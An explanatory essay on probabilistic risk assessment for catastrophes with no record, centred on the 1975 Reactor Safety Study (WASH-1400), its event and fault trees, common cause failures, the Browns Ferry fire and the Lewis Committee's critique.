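# Probabilistic risk assessment of catastrophes that have never occurred

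## Why accidents with no record need a calculated probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to fail badly and how much harm the failure would do. An analyst lists the ways an accident could happen, estimates the probability and harm of each, and combines the results into an overall risk. Engineers have used PRA for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, often for accidents that nobody had yet seen, such as a core melt in a commercial reactor before 1979 or the loss of a Space Shuttle before 1986. Anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) also has no past cases to count.

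The classic case is the American nuclear industry of the early 1970s. A power reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because fragments of split uranium continue to decay in the fuel. If the cooling fails, the fuel can reach about 5,000°F and melt. Engineers call this a core melt, and they regarded it as the only way a reactor could release a very large amount of radioactivity. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out how likely a core melt was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation before the work was finished, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. By then about 50 plants were running. They had accumulated some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without any fuel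 melting, so Rasmussen's team could not measure the risk and had to estimate it.

### What a clean record proves

Two hundred reactor-years without an accident proves little about how low the risk is. Suppose every reactor-year carries the same chance *p* of a core melt, independently of the others. The chance of *n* reactor-years in a row without a melt is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we call such a record surprising when its chance is below 5%, the largest *p* that would not make it surprising satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

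Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they have data on more than 30 patients. For 200 reactor-years, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The Lewis Committee, the panel the regulator had asked to review the Reactor Safety Study, reported that three years after the study came out, the largest commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). That lowers the limit to 1 in 100.

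Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. To support that figure from experience alone, the industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years with no melt, or 600 years of operation by 100 reactors.

The limit of 1 in 100 also doesn't show how much lower the true frequency might be. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000, the chance of 300 reactor-years without an accident was 98.5%. At 1 in 2,000, ten times worse, the chance was still 86%. Because a clean record was nearly as likely at either frequency, it gives almost no help in distinguishing them. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat the record as an upper bound "at best".

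Even the upper limit depends on which reactors are counted. The US Navy had about 2,000 reactor-years of its own, but the committee doubted their relevance. If the Navy's record was equally clean, counting all of it would lower the limit nearly eightfold, to about 1 in 770. Engineers would have to judge whether submarine reactors are similar enough to those in power stations to be counted.

The other standard treatment is Bayesian. The analyst writes down a prior, which is a spread of belief over possible values of the frequency before looking at the record, and then updates it. One convenient prior falls off exponentially and has a mean of 1/*T*. After *n* clean reactor-years the updated belief has the same shape and a mean of 1/(*T* + *n*), as if the analyst had begun with *T* reactor-years of experience already in hand. Here is what 300 clean reactor-years do to three different starting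 points:

| Prior belief about the yearly frequency | Mean before | Mean after 300 clean reactor-years | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 302 | 1 in 100 |
| Exponential, pessimistic | 1 in 500 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 270 |
| Exponential, optimistic | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,300 | 1 in 6,800 |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three, but the optimist's final estimate barely differs from the optimist's prior. For frequencies of 1 in 20,000, the result depends mostly on the choice of prior.

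Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance doesn't solve the problem either, because there are several. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives a mean of about 1 in 600 on the same data, half the uniform prior's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) cites this as a reason to put real information into the prior and to report the whole resulting distribution. An analyst who follows this advice for a reactor still has to find that information somewhere other than in core melts.

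### Splitting the accident into parts

Analysts can use records of smaller failures to calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Reactors had not melted, but their valves had stuck, pumps had stopped and power supplies had failed often enough for people to keep counts. If a core melt requires several such failures together, analysts can estimate the probability of each from its own record and combine the estimates.

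An example in the Lewis Committee's report shows how one recorded failure can be used to estimate the frequency of a rarer event. A transient is a disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, that requires the reactor to shut down. The scram system shuts it down quickly. Regulatory staff wanted to know how often scram would fail during a transient. The only relevant event they had was in Germany, where operators testing a US-designed reactor had found its scram system inoperable. One failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience is about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault goes undiscovered for two weeks on average, so the chance that the scram system is inoperable at any given moment is about 6 in 100,000. The staff assumed six significant transients a year, which gives a transient without scram about once in 2,900 reactor-years.

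If those 659 reactor-years had simply passed without such an accident, the rule of three would have put the limit at 1 in 220. Splitting the accident into parts gave a figure 13 times lower from the same experience. It also required assumptions that the cruder calculation does not need, such as that transients and scram failures are independent, and the whole calculation depends on a single event in Germany.

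*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when a cautious analyst multiplies upper limits for every part. If three independent components have each had 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 for each and so 1 in a million for all three failing together, while the means under a uniform prior multiply to about 1 in 28 million. The threefold margin on each part becomes an unintended 27-fold margin on the whole.

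Lewis and colleagues point out that a theoretical probability needs no data for something as simple as a coin. A reactor is too complicated for a complete calculation, so the analyst relies on simplified models, engineering opinion and, as a last resort, subjective judgement. The committee still endorsed the approach, but one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that anyone could carry it out well enough to be highly confident that the core melt probability was well below "the limit set by experience". This seems the right point to question, because any confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100 has to come entirely from the calculation.

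### What the number means

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981). They propose that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. They object to the common formula of probability times consequence. One chance in 10,000 of killing 10,000 people has the same product as the certain death of one person, but hardly anybody would call those the same risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites the definition for the point that a quantitative analysis must compute both probabilities and consequences.

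The second question depends on the meaning of "probability", which people have long disputed. Kaplan and Garrick settle the dispute by giving each meaning its own term. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, such as the number of meltdowns if this reactor ran for millions of years. A probability is a degree of belief. They measure belief with a lottery basket that holds 1,000 numbered coupons, assigning the value 0.632 to the confidence a person has of drawing number 632 or lower. The same scale works for a horse race tomorrow or an accident that has never happened.

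An estimate of core melt risk should give both a frequency and the analyst's confidence in it. The frequency is unknown, and the analyst's belief is spread over its possible values, so the result should read something like "90% confident that the frequency is no higher than 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year" rather than just "1 in 20,000".

Kaplan and Garrick go further and hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. The table above casts doubt on that claim, because its pessimist and optimist share the same 300 reactor-years of evidence but end with estimates that differ by a factor of 25. One could reply that they started with different background knowledge, which also counts as evidence. That may be true, but no engineer can write down everything behind a hunch about valves, so in practice the disagreement remains.

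### Reactor estimates before 1972

The idea of splitting up the accident was almost twenty years old when Rasmussen took it on, and it had a poor record. It began at Hanford, the government's plutonium production site in Washington state. In the late 1940s, a committee of safety advisers led by the physicist Edward Teller had no way to estimate the chance of a disaster there, so it relied on distance. Its formula for the radius of empty land around a reactor, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of the power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt Hanford reactor needed a five-mile radius, and some of the resulting circles extended beyond the reservation. By 1950, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the committee was saying that proof of a one-in-a-million chance would end its concerns.

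General Electric, which ran the Hanford site, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster. In 1953 its statistics director there wrote a memorandum called "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". It treated a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so that analysts could examine each link separately and then combine the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history, describes how the plan failed within eight months. The staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and their failure data did not suit the statistical method. The statisticians also did not know the reactors, and the engineers did not know statistics. The company kept collecting failure rates for components, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not managed to build a working model.

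Consequences were much easier to estimate than probabilities. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740, 1957) estimated that the worst possible accident at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. For the probability, the Commission had only a poll of experts. Wellock notes that it reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts had refused to give a number because doing so would lend credibility to the idea that the probability could be determined.

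That left the public with a frightening consequence and a probability that no one could defend. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, reactors had grown and the estimated consequences were worse. The Commission hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate how likely such an accident was. One estimate, based on the little operating data available, held that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Officials calculated that 1,000 reactors might then have two major accidents a year. They were apparently reading an upper limit as a forecast, which is easy to do when there is no other number. A second estimate combined failure data with judgement and block diagrams, and gave a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The two methods differed by up to thirteen orders of magnitude. The regulatory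 staff called the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

Better tools came from the missile programme. In 1962 Bell Labs devised the fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and engineers applied it to the Minuteman missile. The nuclear industry adopted it during the 1960s, around the time NASA was trying it and beginning to distrust the numbers. Reactor engineers at first trusted fault trees only for comparing one design with another.

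Until 1966, regulators could argue that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity even if a reactor core melted. That year, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might breach the building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that because nobody could call a disaster impossible any more, the case for safety had to rest on its being improbable.

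The available probability estimates were inadequate. In the argument over transients without scram that began in 1969, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The Commission's own staff adopted an informal goal of one in 10 million for any single accident scenario. By the rule of three, confirming from experience that this goal had been met would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident.

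The Commission came under political pressure in 1970, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. It refused but promised a new study. In March 1972 Hanauer met Rasmussen to plan it, this time with fault trees, faster computers and more operating data. Rasmussen warned that the result would have "a significant lack of precision". Hanauer, who had wondered whether they dared start before they knew how, admitted that the team might have to learn by trying.

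## How event trees and fault trees produce a number

Rasmussen's team began the Reactor Safety Study in the summer of 1972 and finished three years later. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the study involved 60 people, took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million. The agency's historian puts the cost at $3 million in a short NRC retrospective, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. Boeing, which had built the Minuteman missile, supplied fault tree analysts, and several national laboratories contributed people.

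The team had planned to use only fault trees, but soon found that they work well for a single system and poorly for an accident in which several safety systems act in turn and affect one another. So the team adapted the decision tree, which business analysts used to trace the possible results of a choice, by starting it with a broken pipe instead of a choice. This became the event tree, a diagram that runs forward from an initiating event (the first failure or disturbance in an accident) through the success or failure of each safety system. Analysts then use fault trees to calculate the probability that each system fails.

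### Two plants and a list of first failures

A fault tree depends on the piping and wiring of a particular plant, so nobody can draw one for reactors in general. The team picked the largest plant of each main type that was about to start up. Surry 1 in Virginia (788 megawatts) was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania (1,065 megawatts) was a boiling water reactor, which sends steam from the reactor straight to the turbine.

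The team applied the results from these two plants to the 100 plants the country expected to have by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, since most of the others were newer and had to meet stricter rules. That may be right on average, but some of the Surry results depended on layout details that other plants might not share.

To choose initiating events, the team asked how the fuel could produce more heat than the cooling removes. Either a loss of coolant, usually through a broken pipe, or a transient can cause this. Each plant had about ten transients a year, including some planned shutdowns. The team divided pipe breaks by size because small and large breaks require different emergency pumps. It estimated the frequency of breaks equivalent to a hole more than six inches across at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and of those between half an inch and two inches at 1 in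 1,000.

### Drawing the event tree

The main report illustrates the method with a large pipe break and four things that affect the outcome: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment building itself. The analyst writes these across the page in the order they matter. The path splits at each one, upward for success and downward for failure. Four splits give 2⁴ = 16 paths, and each path is an accident sequence.

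The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of every branch along the path. A safety system's failure probability is almost always below one in ten, so the analyst treats the probability of each success as 1 and multiplies the pipe-break frequency by only the failure probabilities. Each probability must be conditional on what has already happened on that path. If the power is out, for example, the probability that the electric pumps fail is 1.

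Many of the 16 paths make no physical sense, and removing them leaves seven. Nothing else works without power, so that branch needs no further splits. If cooling fails, the core melts and will eventually breach the containment, so those paths need no split for whether the containment holds.

The same pruning made the full study possible. The event trees for Surry began with about 130,000 conceivable sequences, and the team used engineering logic to rule out all but about 650. It then grouped sequences that would release similar amounts of radioactivity and kept the most probable ones in each group, 78 in all. It dropped a sequence only if it was about a hundred times less probable than the leading ones, even under the pessimistic assumption that a double or triple failure was as likely as a single one.

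The team also deliberately simplified the trees so that every system either works or fails, and the core either melts completely or stays intact. It counted doubtful cases as failures because it could not calculate partial failures with any confidence.

### AND gates, OR gates and a small approximation

The event tree needs a probability of system failure at every branch. Whole safety systems have failed too rarely to estimate this probability from past failures, so the analyst puts the system's failure at the top of a fault tree and asks what could cause it.

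For example, the safety systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to run the controls that switch the pumps on. Losing either counts as a loss of electric power, so the analyst joins the two failures with an OR gate. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. It is lost only if both sources fail, so the analyst joins those failures with an AND gate.

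For an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If one failure makes the other more likely, the second number has to be the probability of that failure given the first, which can be far higher. For an OR gate the exact formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term corrects for counting twice the cases in which both events happen. When both probabilities are small, the correction is tiny and analysts leave it out, which is called the rare-event approximation. If alternating and direct current fail independently, each with probability 0.001, the approximation gives 0.002 and the exact answer is 0.001999. The approximation errs on the high side, and the error is too large for unreliable parts. For two independent failures with probability 0.3 each, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.51.

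The analyst extends the tree until every branch ends in something with a known failure rate, such as a relay, a gasket or a length of wire. A typical tree in the study had about 300 basic failures, 1,000 gates, and 30,000 combinations of failures that would disable the system. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, two analysts are likely to draw different trees for the same system, and each must decide at some point that the remaining causes are too minor to include.

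### Minimal cut sets in a two-pump system

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of those failures would prevent the top event.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling has two pumps, A and B, and either is enough alone. Each pump fails with probability 0.01. Water from both passes through one valve, V, which fails with probability 0.0001. Cooling therefore fails if V fails, or if A and B both fail. The minimal cut sets are {V} and {A, B}. The combination {V, A} would also stop the cooling, but it isn't minimal because the failure of V alone is enough.

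The probability that cooling fails is the sum over the minimal cut sets:

0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0002.

Multiplying by the frequency of the pipe break gives 0.001 × 0.0002, or 2 in 10 million per year. That is one such accident in five million years of operation, calculated from the failure rates of parts that engineers have seen fail.

Finding the cut sets may look like an unnecessary step here, but it prevents a serious mistake. An analyst could reasonably draw the tree one pump line at a time, with each line failing if its pump or the valve fails. Each line then has a failure probability of 0.0101, and multiplying the two gives 0.000102, about half the right answer. The multiplication has treated one valve as two separate valves that must both fail. Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, removes the error:

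(A or V) and (B or V) = V or (A and B).

With two pumps anyone can see this. With 1,000 gates, and the same component appearing in several places, the team needed a computer.

Cut sets also show which improvements are worth making. A third pump would nearly halve the failure probability, to 0.000101. A fourth would barely reduce it further, because the valve would already account for 99% of it.

### Where the failure rates came from

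A few hundred reactor-years of experience was too little to give reliable failure rates for most components. The team therefore relied mainly on records from other industries, including coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, where pumps and valves work under similar conditions. It checked these records against nuclear experience, including the incident reports for 1972 and 1973. Ordinary records do not cover the hot steam and radiation in which some parts would have to work during an accident. For those parts, the team raised the failure rates based on specialists' judgments of how much worse they would perform.

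Maintenance, as well as breakdowns, contributes to a system's failure probability. If maintenance takes a pump out of service for one hour a week, the pump is unavailable for one hour in 168, or about 0.6% of the time. Early fault trees often left out maintenance and operators' mistakes, and analysts used them to calculate failure probabilities of 1 in 100 million or less for whole systems. With both included, most of the systems in the Reactor Safety Study had failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

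The team gave each component a range of failure rates instead of a single value. For most components the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. Analysts describe such a range by its error factor. Multiplying the median by this factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing the median by it gives the 5th, so a hundredfold range has an error factor of 10. The team assumed that each range followed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A computer then drew a random value for every component, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated the process many times. The spread of the results gave the uncertainty in the system's failure probability.

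Two systems had enough operating experience to check the result, and their predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of about two. The team also cited A. E. Green, who ran a reliability service in Britain and had found that predictions for some 50 system elements agreed with experience to within a factor of four. These comparisons are decent evidence that fault trees can predict how often a pump or control system fails, but much weaker evidence about a core melt, where several such numbers are multiplied together and nobody can check the product.

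### A power failure at Surry

One of the study's actual sequences begins when Surry loses its connection to the grid. The reactor shuts down, but the normal system for removing the remaining heat needs outside power. A backup called auxiliary feedwater must take over. The team calculated the sequence from three numbers:

- The plant loses outside power 0.2 times a year, or once in five years.
- Auxiliary feedwater then fails with probability 0.00015.
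- The grid stays down for more than about an hour, too long to restart normal cooling in time, with probability 0.2.

The product is 6 in a million per reactor-year. The first and last numbers came from records of power failures, and only the middle one needed a fault tree.

The middle number shows why the fault tree has to use the conditions set by the event tree. When outside power is available, auxiliary feedwater fails with probability 0.00004. When outside power is lost, the failure probability is almost four times higher, largely because Surry's two reactors shared a diesel generator. In a power failure the generator could serve only one reactor, which left the other without electricity for some of its feedwater pumps. An analyst who used the ordinary failure probability for this sequence would have underestimated the sequence's probability. By the time the study came out, regulators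 were discouraging such shared generators.

### Adding up the sequences

The team added up the frequencies of the accident sequences for each plant and got about 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years at Surry and 3 at Peach Bottom. The average was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, which would put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The Lewis Committee later judged that the study had understated its uncertainty.

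As a rough check, the team noted that commercial and military reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public. It took this to suggest a frequency below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The calculated frequency was 20 times lower than that limit, and only the calculation supported the difference.

The largest contributor at Surry was the smallest class of pipe break:

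| Size of break | Frequency of the break, per reactor-year | Chance that it leads to a core melt | Resulting core melts, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 330,000 |

This surprised regulators, who had treated the sudden rupture of a large pipe as the most demanding accident a plant had to survive. Large breaks accounted for only about a twentieth of Surry's core melts because, as the table shows, small breaks happen ten times as often and the pumps that respond to them were hardly more reliable than those that respond to large ones. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, quotes Robert Budnitz of the Lewis Committee crediting the study with first showing that small breaks mattered much more than people had thought.

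At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk came from transients. Pipe breaks contributed little because the emergency cooling was more reliable. The team estimated a 1.6 in a million chance of failing to remove the decay heat after a shutdown. With ten shutdowns a year, that gave roughly 1 core melt per 50,000 reactor-years. Failure to shut the reactor down quickly added about 1 per 100,000.

The total was also higher than regulators were used to. It was 50 times the chance of one in a million per reactor-year that people in the industry had often quoted.

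One of the rarer accident sequences was probably the most useful to engineers. At Surry, two one-way valves in a row separated the reactor's coolant, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency cooling pipes built for 600. If both valves failed, those pipes would burst outside the containment, and the plant would lose its coolant and its low-pressure emergency pumps together. The first valve could fail unnoticed. The team put this accident at 4 in a million per reactor-year, a small share of all core melts but a large share of those with the worst releases. They calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. The case for testing would hold even if the estimate of 4 in a million were badly wrong.

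### From melted fuel to deaths

A core melt harms the public only if radioactivity escapes, so the next step is a second event tree for the containment. The team assumed that a molten core would always get out of the building eventually, and used this tree to work out how. At Surry it would most likely melt through the concrete floor within a day, and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity. Peach Bottom had a smaller containment, and gases from the melting core would probably burst it above ground. Core melts at Peach Bottom would therefore tend to be worse than at Surry, though the team estimated that they would be about half as frequent.

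In the power failure at Surry, electricity returns soon enough to run the containment's safety equipment in about half of cases. The cases where it doesn't occur 3 times in a million reactor-years. In those cases, the building bursts from overpressure with probability 0.6, which gives a large release about 2 times in a million reactor-years.

The team sorted the releases into nine categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom. Since the size of each release was uncertain too, the team gave every sequence a 10% chance of belonging to the category above and a 10% chance of belonging to the one below. For some of the larger releases, this step alone raised the probability as much as tenfold.

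A computer model then simulated how the wind would spread the radioactivity. It used 90 starting times from hourly weather records at six representative sites, and census counts in 16 directions around the 68 sites where the 100 reactors had been built or were planned. The team also assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. Altogether, it worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

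For the very worst accident that starts with a small pipe break, the whole calculation comes down to five rounded numbers:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small pipe breaks during the year | 1 in 1,000 |
| The safety system fails | 1 in 100 |
| The containment fails in a way that causes a large release | 1 in 10 |
| The weather is bad | 1 in 10 |
| The wind blows towards a dense population | 1 in 100 |

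The product of the five probabilities is one in a billion per reactor-year. Each of the five is plausible, which is the method's main attraction. Multiplying them assumes that the events are independent, or that each probability is conditional on the events before it. The team considered the objection that a violent storm might cause an accident, and replied that such a storm would also disperse the radioactivity.

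It also argued that a gross error in the safety system's failure probability could raise the final answer only about a hundredfold, since a probability cannot exceed 1. That is true and gives some reassurance about the worst accidents, but very little about core melts, because the same error would raise the frequency of core melts from small breaks to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, a typical core melt would probably kill nobody in the short term, and about 1 in 170 core melts would kill more than ten people. The worst case, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, was 3,300 early deaths. The study estimated that an accident that severe would also cause up to 1,500 cancer deaths a year, or about 45,000 over some 30 years. Many people had expected far worse from any core melt. Bartel reports that Budnitz recalled opponents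 of nuclear power expecting every core melt to contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The study estimated that people might have to move from an area of at most 290 square miles.

The best-known comparison was with meteorites. For 100 reactors, the team put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as its figure for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in the United States. This comparison counted only early deaths and left out later cancers. Nobody had a record of deadly meteorite strikes on American cities either, so the team divided a published worldwide estimate by 16, because the United States has about 6% of the world's land.

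## Failures with a shared cause, and human error

Nearly every very small number in the Reactor Safety Study is the product of several larger ones, but multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers use the term "common cause failure" when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Ignoring such failures can make the product wrong by orders of magnitude.

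Take the cooling system with two pumps and one valve from the previous section. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, so if the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.0001. Now suppose that 10% of pump failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a flooded room or a bad batch of bearings. Analysts call this fraction beta, and the calculation the beta-factor model. It splits each pump's failure probability of 0.01 into 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for failures of that pump alone. The probability that both pumps fail is then

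0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108,

which is almost 11 times the independent figure. Adding 0.0001 for the valve gives 0.00118 for the whole cooling system, compared with 0.0002 before. Cooling fails about six times as often, although neither pump has become less reliable.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. Adding a third identical pump nearly halved the chance of losing the cooling when failures were independent, but it reduces the chance by only 7% if the shared cause would stop that pump too. A pump of a different design in a different room would probably help more. The same arithmetic applies to any set of backups with a common weakness, including AI models that make the same errors.

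Independent failures also give engineers time to learn, as Lewis and colleagues point out. Suppose an accident needs three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance per trial. After 10,000 trials, the chance that the accident has happened is still only about 1%, but engineers will have seen the first failure about 100 times and the first two together about once. A shared cause can produce all three at once without such warning.

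### How the team looked for shared causes

Rasmussen's team knew about the problem, which it called common mode failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), a volume of the study's appendices, describes several ways separate parts can be linked, such as sharing an environment, a design, a manufacturing process, or the people who operate and repair them. The team extended its fault trees far enough that any component shared by two systems would appear in both trees, and Boolean algebra would identify it. Event trees reduced the number of possible interactions to check. For a large pipe break in the boiling water reactor, removing impossible sequences cut that number from about 480,000 to about 1,500.

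The team concluded that shared causes mattered a lot in the event trees but often very little in the fault trees. At worst, a shared cause makes a double failure as likely as a single one, and a single failure could already disable many of the systems. These single failures were often human errors, such as forgetting to reopen a valve after a test. If the valve in the two-pump example failed with probability 0.01 instead of 0.0001, a beta of 10% would raise the chance of losing cooling by only about a tenth.

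This is a good argument for the systems it covers, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that it covered enough. The study team had looked for shared causes only in event trees it had selected for other reasons. A fire or an earthquake might set off a sequence that had seemed negligible when its failures were treated as independent. The team had partly guarded against this by treating double and triple failures as no rarer than single ones when it discarded sequences, but that may not help much when one cause disables many systems together. Six months after the study came out, Rubel (1976), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, still saw little evidence of serious efforts to apply formal reliability methods to such failures.

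### Three control rods

When the team could not model a shared cause directly, it sometimes calculated a lower and an upper bound and took a value between them. This "square-root bounding model" caused more uproar than any other part of the study's statistics. The Lewis Committee thought this was because the mathematics was defined well enough for critics to prove their point, not because the calculation mattered most.

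The committee's example is a set of three adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them stops the chain reaction. Experience suggested that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The team estimated how often three given neighbours would all fail:

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: the rods fail independently | (1/10,000)³ | 1 in a trillion |
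| Upper bound: when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 in a million |
| Estimate: the geometric mean of the bounds | √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) | 1 in a billion |

The geometric mean lies halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The team justified using it by assuming that the possible values followed a lognormal distribution, with the bounds symmetric around the median.

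Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the upper bound was equally far off in the other direction. They also saw no reason to choose a lognormal distribution. A normal distribution would give the arithmetic mean of the same bounds, about 5 in 10 million, which is 500 times the geometric mean that the lognormal gives. The committee rounds the arithmetic mean to 1 in a million.

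Suppose that one of the two models is right. The overall probability is then the average of their answers, each weighted by the chance that the model is correct. An analyst who gives the shared-cause model a 1% chance gets 1 in 100 million, ten times the study's figure. To get the study's 1 in a billion, the analyst must be 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently. That much confidence is hard to justify for similar rods side by side in the same reactor.

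The committee preferred the regulatory staff's later estimate of about 6 failures per 100,000 demands, which is four to five times the study's estimate. The staff based their figure on the one scram system failure in Germany. Because they counted failures of the whole system, the figure already includes any shared causes that had shown up, and they did not have to guess how the rod failures were linked.

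Still, one event is weak evidence. The standard 90% interval for a rate based on a single event runs from about a twentieth of the estimate to nearly five times it, which here is from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. The study's figure falls inside this range, so the German failure does not prove it wrong. For such cases, the committee itself advised giving bounds instead of a single number, provided they were narrow enough to be useful, and carrying them through the rest of the calculation.

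The disagreement mattered most for Peach Bottom, where failure to shut the reactor down quickly accounted for about a third of the estimated core melts. The team had already tripled the probability of some of these sequences after comments on its draft, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). If such a failure was another four or five times more likely and nothing else changed, the plant's estimated probability of a core melt would roughly double.

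### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of the study, human error started a fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Regulations required the cables of redundant safety systems to run separately, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable them all, but the plant had violated those rules. The fire knocked out several systems that were supposed to be independent. Lewis and colleagues call it the most serious accident at any US commercial reactor up to then.

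Decay heat kept boiling away the reactor's water, which the operators had to replace. They used relief valves to let out steam and keep the pressure low. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of water was a pump in the control rod system, which could not supply enough for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

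Rasmussen's team added the fire to its final report, calculated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt, and said that the addition had no significant effect on the study's results. Roughly, one such fire in the 200 to 300 reactor-years of experience, with a 1 in 300 chance of a melt, gives one core melt per 60,000 to 90,000 reactor-years, which is only between a fifth and a third of the study's total rate. If the chance of a melt had been 1 in 30, the estimated rate of core melts from fires alone would have been higher than the rate from everything else in the study.

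So the conclusion depended heavily on the figure of 1 in 300, and the committee did not trust the reasoning behind it. As part of that reasoning, the team estimated how likely the last four relief valves had been to fail earlier, which would have been more dangerous because the reactor was boiling away its water faster then. The team assumed an exponential distribution, the usual model for parts that fail at random and do not wear out. Under this model, the chance of failure by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average time to failure. The team had only one observation, 5.5 hours, and used it for *T*. The chance of failure before 5.5 hours is therefore 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

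This formula gives a 63% chance of an earlier failure however long the valves lasted. It would have given the same figure for ten minutes or ten days, so the figure contains no information about the valves.

Lewis and colleagues looked instead at why the valves had failed. All four valves ran on compressed air from the same tank, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often to keep the pressure down. The time of failure depended on how much air the tank held and how quickly the operators used it, not on chance. The committee applied the same model to a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. Under the model, the car has about one chance in seven of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

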